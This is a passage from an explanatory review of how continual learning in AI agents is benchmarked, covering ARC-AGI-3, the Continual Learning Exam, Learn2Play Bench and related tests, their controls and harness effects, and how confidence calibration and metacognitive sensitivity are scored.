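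Chance may explain some of the difference between those two baselines. Asawa and colleagues ran the stateless version only once per system and task, because the order of the instances can't affect a system that starts afresh on each one. But a language model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The published margins of error don't include this variation in the baseline, so the true uncertainty about gain is larger than they indicate.

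*MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in coding agents, deals with chance by running the agent without memory three more times. Part of its analysis covers only the 68 tasks that the agent failed in all three runs, where success is less likely to be luck. On these tasks, the agent without memory passed 18 per cent of the software tests that a correct repair should fix, compared with 23 to 29 per cent with memory, depending on the setting. However, selecting tasks that the agent failed also lowers the baseline, and a fourth run without memory would probably have solved a few of them.

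The maximum causes a different problem, because in several tasks no learner could reach it. A perfect score on the database task requires forty correct answers without a single query, but even a system that knew the whole layout would need a query to count the verified purchases. In spectrum monitoring, the scoring covers 13 channels from the first scan, although eight of them are almost silent for the first thirty scans. The poker maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows every opponent's strategy before the first hand. The leading system's 25.4 per cent therefore understates, by an unknown amount, how much it learned of what could be learned.

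Giving a system the hidden structure outright would show how well it could do with the right knowledge. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) includes a condition in which the agent receives a breakdown of each character into its parts. The agent used the breakdown well, while agents that had only their memories developed nothing as useful, so their trouble was evidently in finding the structure. The experiment doesn't show that any agent could have found it, because the breakdown contained information about each target that practice might never reveal. The same condition would help with the cohort studies. If systems still did badly after testers told them what determines survival, their problem would be in using the knowledge.

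### What did the experience teach?

A positive gain shows that earlier experience helped, but the useful part may have little to do with the environment. After ten database questions, a system has seen ten examples of the answer format and has probably learned that short searches score higher. Both lessons would be just as useful with a different database. The stateless system can't retain either lesson, so both add to the measured gain.

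A tester could separate knowledge of a database from familiarity with the question format by giving the system an irrelevant history, with the same number of questions, format and budget but about another database. Suppose a system scores 0.20 with no history, 0.35 with the irrelevant one and 0.80 with the relevant one. Of the 0.60 gain, 0.15 would come from familiarity with the format and 0.45 from knowledge of the database. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* likewise calls for tests that separate changes in behaviour from the effect of having more text in the context. Zhao and colleagues used a similar control in their safety experiments, replacing an agent's experience with instructions of the same length.

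The tester could instead keep the real questions and shuffle the feedback among them, so that the history looks normal but teaches nothing reliable. However, false feedback may impair the system's performance, so it could score higher with its real history merely because that history isn't misleading. A truthful but irrelevant history is a fairer baseline.

Another approach is to teach every system the format beforehand. In *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026), all the learning methods start with the same short text, which explains how to use the tools, check results and present an answer but contains no solutions. Each method revises the text as the agent works through 40 tasks from each benchmark. The testers then freeze the text and try it on 80 new tasks per benchmark. Because the starting text already covers the format, familiarity with the format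 can explain less of the improvement. Freezing the text also prevents the system from learning more during the test, so the test measures what it learned from the earlier tasks.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests the agent on the same hidden tasks before its first update and after every later decision about its memory, so a change in the score can't come from easier questions. A separate set of tasks, held back until the end, helps detect memories that just happen to suit the repeated tasks. But each type of skill has only one repeated task and two final ones, so a single lucky answer can change the score substantially.

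Testers also have to control the order of the tasks. *LifeMem* (2026) ran one memory system on tasks grouped by similarity and on the same tasks in random order. The system scored 44.1 on the grouped order and 39.6 on the random order with GPT-4o-mini, and 48.0 and 44.3 with a DeepSeek model. A fair comparison of two memory systems therefore requires the same task order for both. Shuffling the tasks can't replace an irrelevant history as a control, because the system still has the same experience available. Asawa and colleagues change the order of instances within each stage from run to run, except where the task fixes it. *AgentStream* (2026) varies the arrangement by testing agents on isolated tasks and on different kinds of task stream.

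It also helps to know which part of the work improved. A database system can earn a higher reward by using fewer queries or by giving fewer wrong answers. Much of the leading system's gain came from avoiding the zero scores that its stateless version often received. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on a series of machine-learning research problems, separately measures how experience changes an agent's starting point, its search for solutions and its final result. A similar breakdown for the database would show whether a system had learned where things are or had only become more careful.

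### How AgentCL varies the experience

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of task sequence that differ in how useful earlier experience is. In a "compositional" stream, later tasks can reuse something from earlier ones, such as a piece of a solution, some evidence or a way of working. For example, an early coding task might ask for a function that reads dates, and a later one for a calendar that needs it. In a "naive" stream, earlier work isn't guaranteed to be useful. If a memory system helps in the compositional stream but makes no difference in the naive one, familiarity with the format is an unlikely explanation, because both streams provide plenty of it.

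Shu and colleagues compared several memory designs on coding, research and language tasks. The naive streams barely distinguished good designs from bad ones, while the compositional streams separated them more clearly. A test with unrelated tasks could therefore lead researchers to conclude that all memory systems are equally good, when the tasks gave none of them much to remember. The gains from memory were often small in the naive streams and on held-out tasks outside the sequence, and some systems did worse than they would have without a memory.

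The coding scores suggest how large the difference can be, though they come from Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, an automatically compiled table that may contain errors. An agent without memory scored 44.8 in both the compositional and naive streams, which suggests that the tasks were equally hard. The best memory system, MemProbe, scored 66.7 in the compositional stream, and another memory system scored 44.5 in the naive stream. Shu and colleagues designed MemProbe themselves to study how memory choices affect learning.

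The compositional streams test whether a system can reuse earlier work that the designers made reusable. In real work, only some of what came before is reusable, so a high score on these streams doesn't predict an equal benefit in an office. AgentCL and Continual Learning Bench complement each other because Shu and colleagues vary how useful the experience is, while Asawa and colleagues use tasks that experts judged realistic and change the environment partway through.

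### Resetting a system that has changed

All these comparisons assume that the tester can return a system to its initial state. Clearing the context is enough for a plain language model, but an agent can keep its experience in more places. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, mention its compressed history, its growing memory store and the facts it has revised. In the sales task, the agent can also save programs and trained forecasting models in a folder that carries over from year to year. If the tester cleared the conversation but left the folder, the "stateless" system would still have its most useful work, which would make its baseline too high and its measured gain too low.

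Systems that learn by changing their weights need a different kind of reset. To get a clean baseline, the tester can save a copy of the weights before the first instance and load it again before each stateless instance. Asking the system to ignore or unlearn its experience would not be enough, because traces could remain. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that a lesson stored in a notes file is a separate entry, which someone can find and delete, while a lesson stored in the weights is spread across many numbers and is much harder to remove.

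An outsider can save and restore a model that runs on their own computers. With a commercial model, the company would have to do this, and would also have to save and restore any memory that the model keeps on its servers. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark accepts systems that change their weights, but the first twelve all learned through text in the context. The published gains therefore don't yet show whether learning in the weights would work better.

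## What do the newer tests of learning find, and where do they fall short?

Continual Learning Bench corrects for what a system already knew by subtracting the score it gets without experience. Testers can also try to limit the effect of prior knowledge by inventing tasks that no model could have seen in training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI researchers, did this in March 2026 with 135 small video games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

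The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes solve it, and the later ones combine rules the player can work out while playing. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as key icons, and tried to avoid resembling existing games. People can solve most of the games in a few minutes.

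The score measures how much experience a system needs before it can win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news article from the launch, gives the formula for each level:

Level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Only moves count, so reasoning for longer between them does not lower a model's score. Later levels carry more weight than early ones.

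The foundation has changed how it describes the human baseline. At launch, it was the second-best result among ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes it as the median number of moves among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. Although people solved every game, a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score at 48 per cent. OpenAI was explaining its own model's low score, so it had a reason to prefer a low human estimate.

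AI systems started near zero. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The next models scored lower, with 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7 according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

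With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in the games they solved. The score therefore depends mostly on whether a model works out the rules.

### Learning a game or learning the genre

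The models haven't seen these particular games before, but they are now familiar with this type of game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit a familiar format by having a model invent millions of tasks in it, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. The model then needs to learn much less during the test, because its training already covered most of what the test could contain.

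The foundation believes something like this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Both used grids in which each number stood for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

The evidence about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, is similar but weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules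 in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Such training may make a model better at learning puzzle games, a real ability but a much narrower one than the benchmark's designers had in mind. Keeping the test games hidden offers some protection. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one prizewinner in the ARC-AGI-3 competition said results on the public games were a poor guide to the official ranking. However, hiding a game only keeps developers from training on its solution, and they can still train on the format.

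A control run that started Astra on the fifth level would help separate the two explanations. The published scores come from complete games, so they don't show how well Astra would do on that level without having played the first four. If it did almost as well as in a complete game, it would have little to learn from the game itself.

### The model or the whole system

The choice of harness changed one model's score by 37 points. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that the model's maker offers its customers. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

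OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

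The harness affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, points out that much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. That comparison mixes harnesses, because Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness.

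ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built software around it. An experiment with Duke University supports this concern: Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game, The Decoder reported.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, want testers to evaluate the whole system. They argue that people are modular too, because the human brain has different systems for different functions. They acknowledge that tools can distort the result, and say that people in a comparison study should at least have the same tools as the AI.

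ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard that condition is to meet. Its human testers had no scratch pad, while Astra keeps written notes even in the standard harness. But a language model, unlike a person, needs notes to remember its previous move. In a third set-up, Astra could also run code, and it built maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

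François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposes a more useful rule in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that comparisons may be uneven because companies' settings will differ, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

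Chollet's rule suits tests of learning especially well, because no such test can measure a model without the harness that supplies its memory. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapter gives a better idea of what customers would get. ARC Prize now publishes both. Researchers can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. With the standard harness, they can see what Astra has learned by reading its notes, which record the rules and planned moves in a compact code that the model made up.

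### Five assignments in a row

Games have little in common with the work of the office assistant that has to remember how a company stores its prices. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to that work. More than fifty professionals based its 120 tasks on their own jobs, in fields from finance to healthcare. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent has to pass one to receive the next.

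In one ladder, a team makes chips from an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chip. It then uses that list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the result for security, and writes a notice for customers about chips already on the market. It works with real files and 19 simulated applications, such as email and Slack, which keep the changes it makes.

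Seventeen combinations of harness and model took the exam, each attempting all the ladders in a fixed order. The model's weights stayed the same, but the harness could carry memories from one ladder to the next. In the first run, an agent had one attempt at each assignment. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirements it had missed and could try once more. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels in the first run and 47.7 per cent in the second. It completed 23.3 per cent of the ladders in the second run.

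These figures are weak evidence about learning, because the main results include no run without experience. Comparing the two runs doesn't solve this, because agents could accumulate experience in both, and a second attempt would raise some scores even without feedback. *Continual Learning Exam* describes the missing comparison, in which the tester would reset the harness before each ladder and keep everything else the same.

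The rule that a failure ends the ladder makes the results harder still to interpret. Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures, so the pass rate has to fall from one level to the next, even if the agent is improving. The published percentages for Opus 5 in the second run correspond to these numbers of ladders:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
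| Reached the level | 120 | 103 | 68 | 47 | 40 |
| Passed it | 103 | 68 | 47 | 40 | 28 |
| Published pass rate (of 120) | 86% | 57% | 39% | 33% | 23% |
| Pass rate among those that reached it | 86% | 66% | 69% | 85% | 70% |

The published rate drops at every level, but the rate among the ladders still in progress shows no steady decline. An agent that never learns and has a 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment would finish 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of the ladders and clear 46 per cent of all levels, almost the same as Opus 5. Low totals therefore don't prove that an agent failed to learn.

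The bottom row doesn't prove that Opus 5 learned either. Opus 5 reached level 5 on the 40 ladders that suited it best, so a high pass rate there may reflect easier subjects. However, the later assignments also have more requirements, which would tend to lower the pass rate. There is hardly any evidence about how weak systems perform at the later levels. In the first run, GLM 5.3 in the OpenClaw harness reached level 3 on only five ladders and failed on all five.

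Testers could solve this problem by using a feature of the exam that lets them start an agent at any level and supply the files that the earlier levels would have produced. Comparing agents that start at level 4 with agents that worked their way up would show how much the experience helped, and every system would face the same assignments. But the main experiments always start at level 1, so they don't make this comparison.

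Grading adds some uncertainty. Another AI model checks each submission against an average of 27 requirements, and a single failed requirement fails the whole level. The grader agreed with people on 96.9 per cent of individual requirements. If its mistakes were independent, it would misjudge at least one requirement on more than half of the levels. Many of those mistakes wouldn't change whether the level passes, and mistakes probably cluster in difficult assignments, but agreement on whole levels must be lower than 96.9 per cent.

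### Hidden rules in text games

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains twenty text games whose rules are unfamiliar or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but working hard doesn't. The agent knows its goal and the available actions but has to find out by trial what the actions do. It plays each game five times, or ten if the game is difficult. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts but the rules stay the same, so repeating the same moves isn't enough.

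Li and colleagues report the best score and the average score, on a scale that runs to 100. They measure learning by subtracting the average of the first attempts from that of the last (two attempts at each end of a five-attempt game, and three in a ten-attempt game). For three of the models, they also ran a version that forgot everything between attempts:

| Model and memory | Average score | Last attempts minus first |
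|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, no memory between attempts | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3, full record of earlier attempts | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between attempts | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, full record of earlier attempts | 48.2 | +11.4 |

Both models improved only when they could remember, which is good evidence that they learned the games. The measure is imprecise, though. An agent with no memory has no reason to get worse, so the 5.1-point drop must come from chance or from later versions of a game being harder. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. With OpenCode, a more flexible harness, Qwen 3.8 Max improved by 25.2 points, Astra by 23.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 by 23.0, which is close to a tie.

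On all four of the paper's measures, Kimi K3 did better with the full record of its experience than with any of four methods that distil experience into lessons, rules or procedures. This may be because a summary can preserve a mistake. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one failed combination led an agent to write a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The full record would have kept the original evidence. With Opus 5, the full record lost its advantage, and a different method led on each of several measures.

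Agents sometimes failed even after learning a rule. In a game about an inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but didn't plan ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to sleep.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best human players outperform the best agent. The top player did have a higher peak score than Opus 5.5, 84.3 against 80.1. But they chose the top player by that same score, which favours the human side, and the five best players averaged only 75.1. Opus 5.5 also had the higher average over all attempts, 61.0 against the top player's 53.5.

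### Faster research, but not better results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, by Qin, Deng and colleagues, has the clearest control among these benchmarks. Agents build machine-learning models for three to five related problems in a row, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of the agent keeps its conversation and files, and the other starts each problem afresh. The problems cover nine families, including forecasting traffic and finding equations that fit noisy data. The answers differ from problem to problem, so an agent has to reuse its methods.

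The main measure is the average quality of an agent's best solution so far over the whole time limit, counting as zero until the first valid submission. Suppose two agents each submit one solution worth 80 points, with a 30-minute limit. The first submits after 3 minutes and averages 80 × 27/30 = 72 points. The second submits after 12 minutes and averages 80 × 18/30 = 48 points, 24 fewer than the first, although its solution is equally good.

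All five agents did better on this measure with experience:

| Agent | Gain in research efficiency |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 |

Experience mostly made the agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents' best solutions were 24.0 points ahead on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. That is nearly a third of the usual time limit, so the earlier start probably accounts for much of Kimi K3's gain. It could have saved that time by knowing how to approach the problem, or merely by having working code at hand.

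To find out what carried over, the researchers also gave agents written insights from earlier problems, either relevant or shuffled. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and searched, but didn't consistently improve the final result. Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining knowledge and using it well are separate abilities.

Chance could explain the smaller gains. The researchers repeated the comparison only for Sol, and its efficiency gains varied by up to 7.14 points between runs. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects, but it is larger than the average gain of either Sol or GPT-5.4. The gains may still be real, because an average over nine families should vary less than a single result, and all five gains are positive.

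### Learning in the context or in the weights

In all the experiments so far, agents learned through text in their context, as in the first results from Continual Learning Bench. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared this with changing the model's weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of file-handling apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. They ran the tasks in each environment in five different orders.

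The model made sixteen scored attempts at each task and could learn from them only afterwards, so its success on a task always reflected what it had learned from earlier tasks. In the simplest arrangement, the harness kept records of past attempts in the model's context. The researchers also tried two ways of training a small set of extra weights. One, GRPO, compares the attempts at a task and makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The other, SDPO, trains the model to imitate what it would have done with hindsight, for example after seeing a successful attempt.

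Without experience, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. The best method of keeping records in the context raised this to 49.4 per cent, more than any method that only changed weights. Combining records with GRPO gave the best result, 51.6 per cent. GRPO raised the overall average whichever records the harness kept, while SDPO helped only sometimes.

The two kinds of learning affected behaviour differently. With past attempts in its context, the model looked up less information, presumably because it already knew its surroundings, but it also often skipped checks that the current task required. For example, an agent that remembers how a database is organised may submit a repaired query without testing it. When the researchers added GRPO training, the model still looked up less but checked its work more often, so training seems to have taught it how to use its memory.

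This comparison is fair, but its result may not hold for larger models or longer use. The longest sequence had 44 tasks, and accumulating records take up limited space in the context, while changes to the weights take up none. Few users would also let an assistant attempt each job sixteen times. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment with adversarial instructions in which changing the weights worked better than learning in context.

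### What the tests cover

The benchmarks differ in the features that a test of learning needs:

| | Time span | Feedback | Control run | Drift | Human comparison | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-3** | One game of six or more levels | Effects of each move | None in the published scores | New mechanics within a game | About 500 members of the public | Yes, besides 25 public games |
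| **Continual Learning Exam** | Up to 600 assignments | Pass or fail; a hint in the second run | Described, but not in the main results | No planned change of rules | None | Tasks are public; agents can't see the grading criteria |
| **Learn2Play Bench** | 5 or 10 attempts per game | Effects of each action and a final score | Yes, for three models | Scenery changes, rules don't | Yes, mainly the best players | Agents can't see the game code |
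| **Continual AutoResearch** | 3 to 5 problems | Results of the agent's own experiments | Yes, for every agent | Old solutions stop fitting | None | Public datasets under neutral names, with hidden test scores |
| **Context-or-weights study** | 21 to 44 tasks | Success, score and comments | Yes | None planned | None | None; tasks come from public benchmarks |

No benchmark in the table has every feature. Of the two with human players, one has no control run and the other lacks one for most of its models. The two with the most complete controls have no human players. Real concept drift is almost absent. Continual Learning Bench has the better test of it, a database migration. Continual AutoResearch comes close with an equation that lacks a symmetry the earlier ones had, which exposes agents that apply an old trick without checking. None of the benchmarks includes a delay of days or weeks in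 which an agent could forget.

These benchmarks mostly test one of the six kinds of learning that Burnell and colleagues list, which is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. They also test learning of associations and concepts, since a player has to connect a button with its effect and work out what sort of object a coloured shape is. Agents also use procedural learning when they repeat a game or reuse a method of work. But a single score covers all of these, so a low one doesn't show which kind of learning failed.

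None of the tests measures observational learning, where an agent learns by watching someone else do the job. MemoryBench comes closest, since its systems read comments on another model's answers. Language learning is nearly absent too. Some assignments in the Continual Learning Exam involve unfamiliar software tools, which Burnell and colleagues count as language, but no test has an agent learn a new vocabulary or grammar. Both gaps matter in practice because new employees learn much of a job by watching colleagues and picking up the firm's jargon.

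### Do the tests agree about which systems learn best?

Six models took both the Continual Learning Exam and Learn2Play Bench. The table uses each model's best harness in the exam, and OpenCode for the games:

| Model | Exam: levels cleared in the second run | Exam: rise from the first run | Games: best score | Games: last attempts minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | +5.5 | 74.5 | +21.3 |
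| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.2% | +13.2 | 55.9 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 33.7% | +8.3 | 58.3 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.2% | +5.3 | 57.0 | +14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.3% | +5.5 | 54.2 | +14.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 26.7% | +1.0 | 72.5 | +25.2 |

Opus 5 has the best score in both the games and the exam, and it also beats Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. The other models' results differ between the two. Qwen 3.8 Max improves most in the games but is last in the exam, where feedback and a second attempt hardly help it. Sonnet 5 benefits most from the second attempt in the exam, but its best scores in the games are among the lowest. In Continual AutoResearch, Kimi K3 gains nearly three times as much as Opus 5, although Opus 5 improves more than Kimi K3 in the games.

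Part of the disagreement comes from the harnesses. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Their average score on the exam's second run was 28.2 per cent in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw, a larger gap than the one between most neighbouring models in the table. The columns also measure different things. A second attempt at a report tests whether an agent can repair its work from a hint, while the fifth round of a game tests whether it has worked out a rule. Running the same models on both benchmarks in one harness, several times each, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

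## How is a system's confidence in its own answers scored?

Tests of metacognitive monitoring usually compare a system's confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right. The tester needs questions with known answers, a way to obtain the system's confidence, and a formula that turns the results into a score. All three affect the outcome, and changing the formula can reverse the ranking of two systems.

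### Three ways to obtain confidence

The simplest way is to include in the question a request for the system to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty). This works with any chatbot, including commercial ones whose internal calculations outsiders can't see. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) describes it as the main method for such models.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can use those as its confidence instead. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives the letter for Sydney a probability of 0.7 and the letter for Canberra 0.3. The model then answers Sydney, which is wrong, with 70 per cent confidence.

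Another way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are Sydney, the confidence is again 70 per cent. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so all ten answers will normally be Sydney and the agreement will be 100 per cent.

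Probability and agreement match in this example because the answer is a single letter. In a free-form answer, the probability is split between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each can have a low probability even if the model always names the same city. Counting agreement avoids this if someone groups the answers that mean the same thing. Reasoning can instead make the probability too high. Once a model has written out an argument that ends in Sydney, its final answer is almost certain to be Sydney, so the probability of that answer is little guide to whether the argument was sound. Any of these methods can also show high confidence in a misconception that is common in the training text.

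The stated number can differ from the other two because the model generates it like any other text, and some numbers are more common in text than others. Dai and Wang examined the five most probable tokens when two open models were about to state their confidence. Multiples of five had 92 per cent of the probability in one model and 94 per cent in the other. They take this as a sign that habits with numbers shape the ratings more than self-assessment does. But people also round to the nearest five, and a rounded number can still reflect a real estimate. Liu and colleagues' survey cites better evidence of a mismatch. In several experiments, leading models largely failed to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, whether in numbers or in words such as "likely".

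### Calibration, and telling right from wrong

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To measure it, testers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 80 to 90 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

Calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

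The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance from the confidence:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. Neither directly measures metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones. To measure that, testers set a confidence threshold and record what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. They repeat this for every threshold and plot one share against the other. The area under the resulting curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.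 Papers call this measure AUROC or AUC2.

Suppose two models each get six of ten questions right. Model A gives a confidence of 60 per cent for every answer. Model B gives 99 per cent when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (single bin) | 0 | 0.354 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.324 |
| Area under the curve | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A's average confidence equals its accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. B's average confidence is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.90) / 10 = 0.954, which is 0.354 above its accuracy. B also has the worse Brier score, because each of its four confident errors adds 0.81 to the total. A scores better on both measures, but its ratings don't help a user find its four errors. A user could find all four of B's errors by checking every answer rated below 95.

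A user who took B's numbers at face value would expect nine out of ten of its "90 per cent" answers to be right, when all of them are wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, therefore treat both properties as vital. Poor calibration is easier to repair, though. A developer who saw B's record on earlier questions could relabel its 99s as "right" and its 90s as "wrong", and if the pattern held, B would have a Brier score of zero. Relabelling can't help A, because it gives every answer the same number. The assistant that was 95 per cent sure of every answer but right on only 80 per cent has the same problem. Saying 80 per cent instead would cut its calibration error from 0.15 to zero, but its ratings still wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

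The calibration error also depends on the bins. If B's 90s and 99s go into separate bins, its error is 0.366 instead of 0.354. The effect can be larger with real data. Dai and Wang scored a set of GPT-5.2's answers using ten bins of equal width and got an error of 0.082. Using ten bins with equal numbers of answers, they got 0.051 for the same set. A difference of a few hundredths between two models in separate papers may therefore come from the binning.

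### Why easy questions raise the score

The area under the curve doesn't use bins and doesn't change if a model is overconfident throughout, but it depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model can answer 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and guesses on the other 80, getting 40 of them right by luck. It rates the 20 answers "sure" and the 80 guesses "unsure". No model could judge its own answers better, yet its area is only 0.67, because two thirds of its right answers are lucky guesses with the same rating as its errors.

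On an easier test, the same model might know 80 answers and get 10 of its 20 guesses right. Only 10 of its 90 right answers would then share a rating with the errors, and the area would rise to 0.94, even though the model monitored itself perfectly on both tests.

People's sensitivity scores also rise when a task gets easier. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) reports substantial increases in five common measures of sensitivity, including the area under the curve, across three large sets of data on visual judgments. A newer AI model that gets more questions right can therefore score higher on sensitivity without being any better at judging its own answers.

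### Correcting for difficulty

Psychologists deal with this by estimating how sensitive a system's confidence could have been, given how well it did the task. Their method comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The method applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

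The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, which is a position on a single line. Positive sentences produce evidence that follows a bell curve around an average μ₂, and negative ones follow a bell curve around a lower average μ₁. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The system answers "positive" whenever the evidence is above a cut-off k. Two shares can then be counted:

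- The hit rate H is the share of positive sentences that the system calls positive.
- The false-alarm rate F is the share of negative sentences that it wrongly calls positive.

Let z be the function that converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Under the assumptions above, z(H) = μ₂ − k and z(F) = μ₁ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

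d' = z(H) − z(F) = μ₂ − μ₁

The distance between the two curves, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well the system can tell positive sentences from negative ones. A system with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent has a d' of 1 − (−1) = 2. If the system becomes more inclined to answer "positive", both rates may rise, for example to 93 and 31 per cent. Its accuracy then falls from 84 to 81 per cent, but its d' is still about 2.

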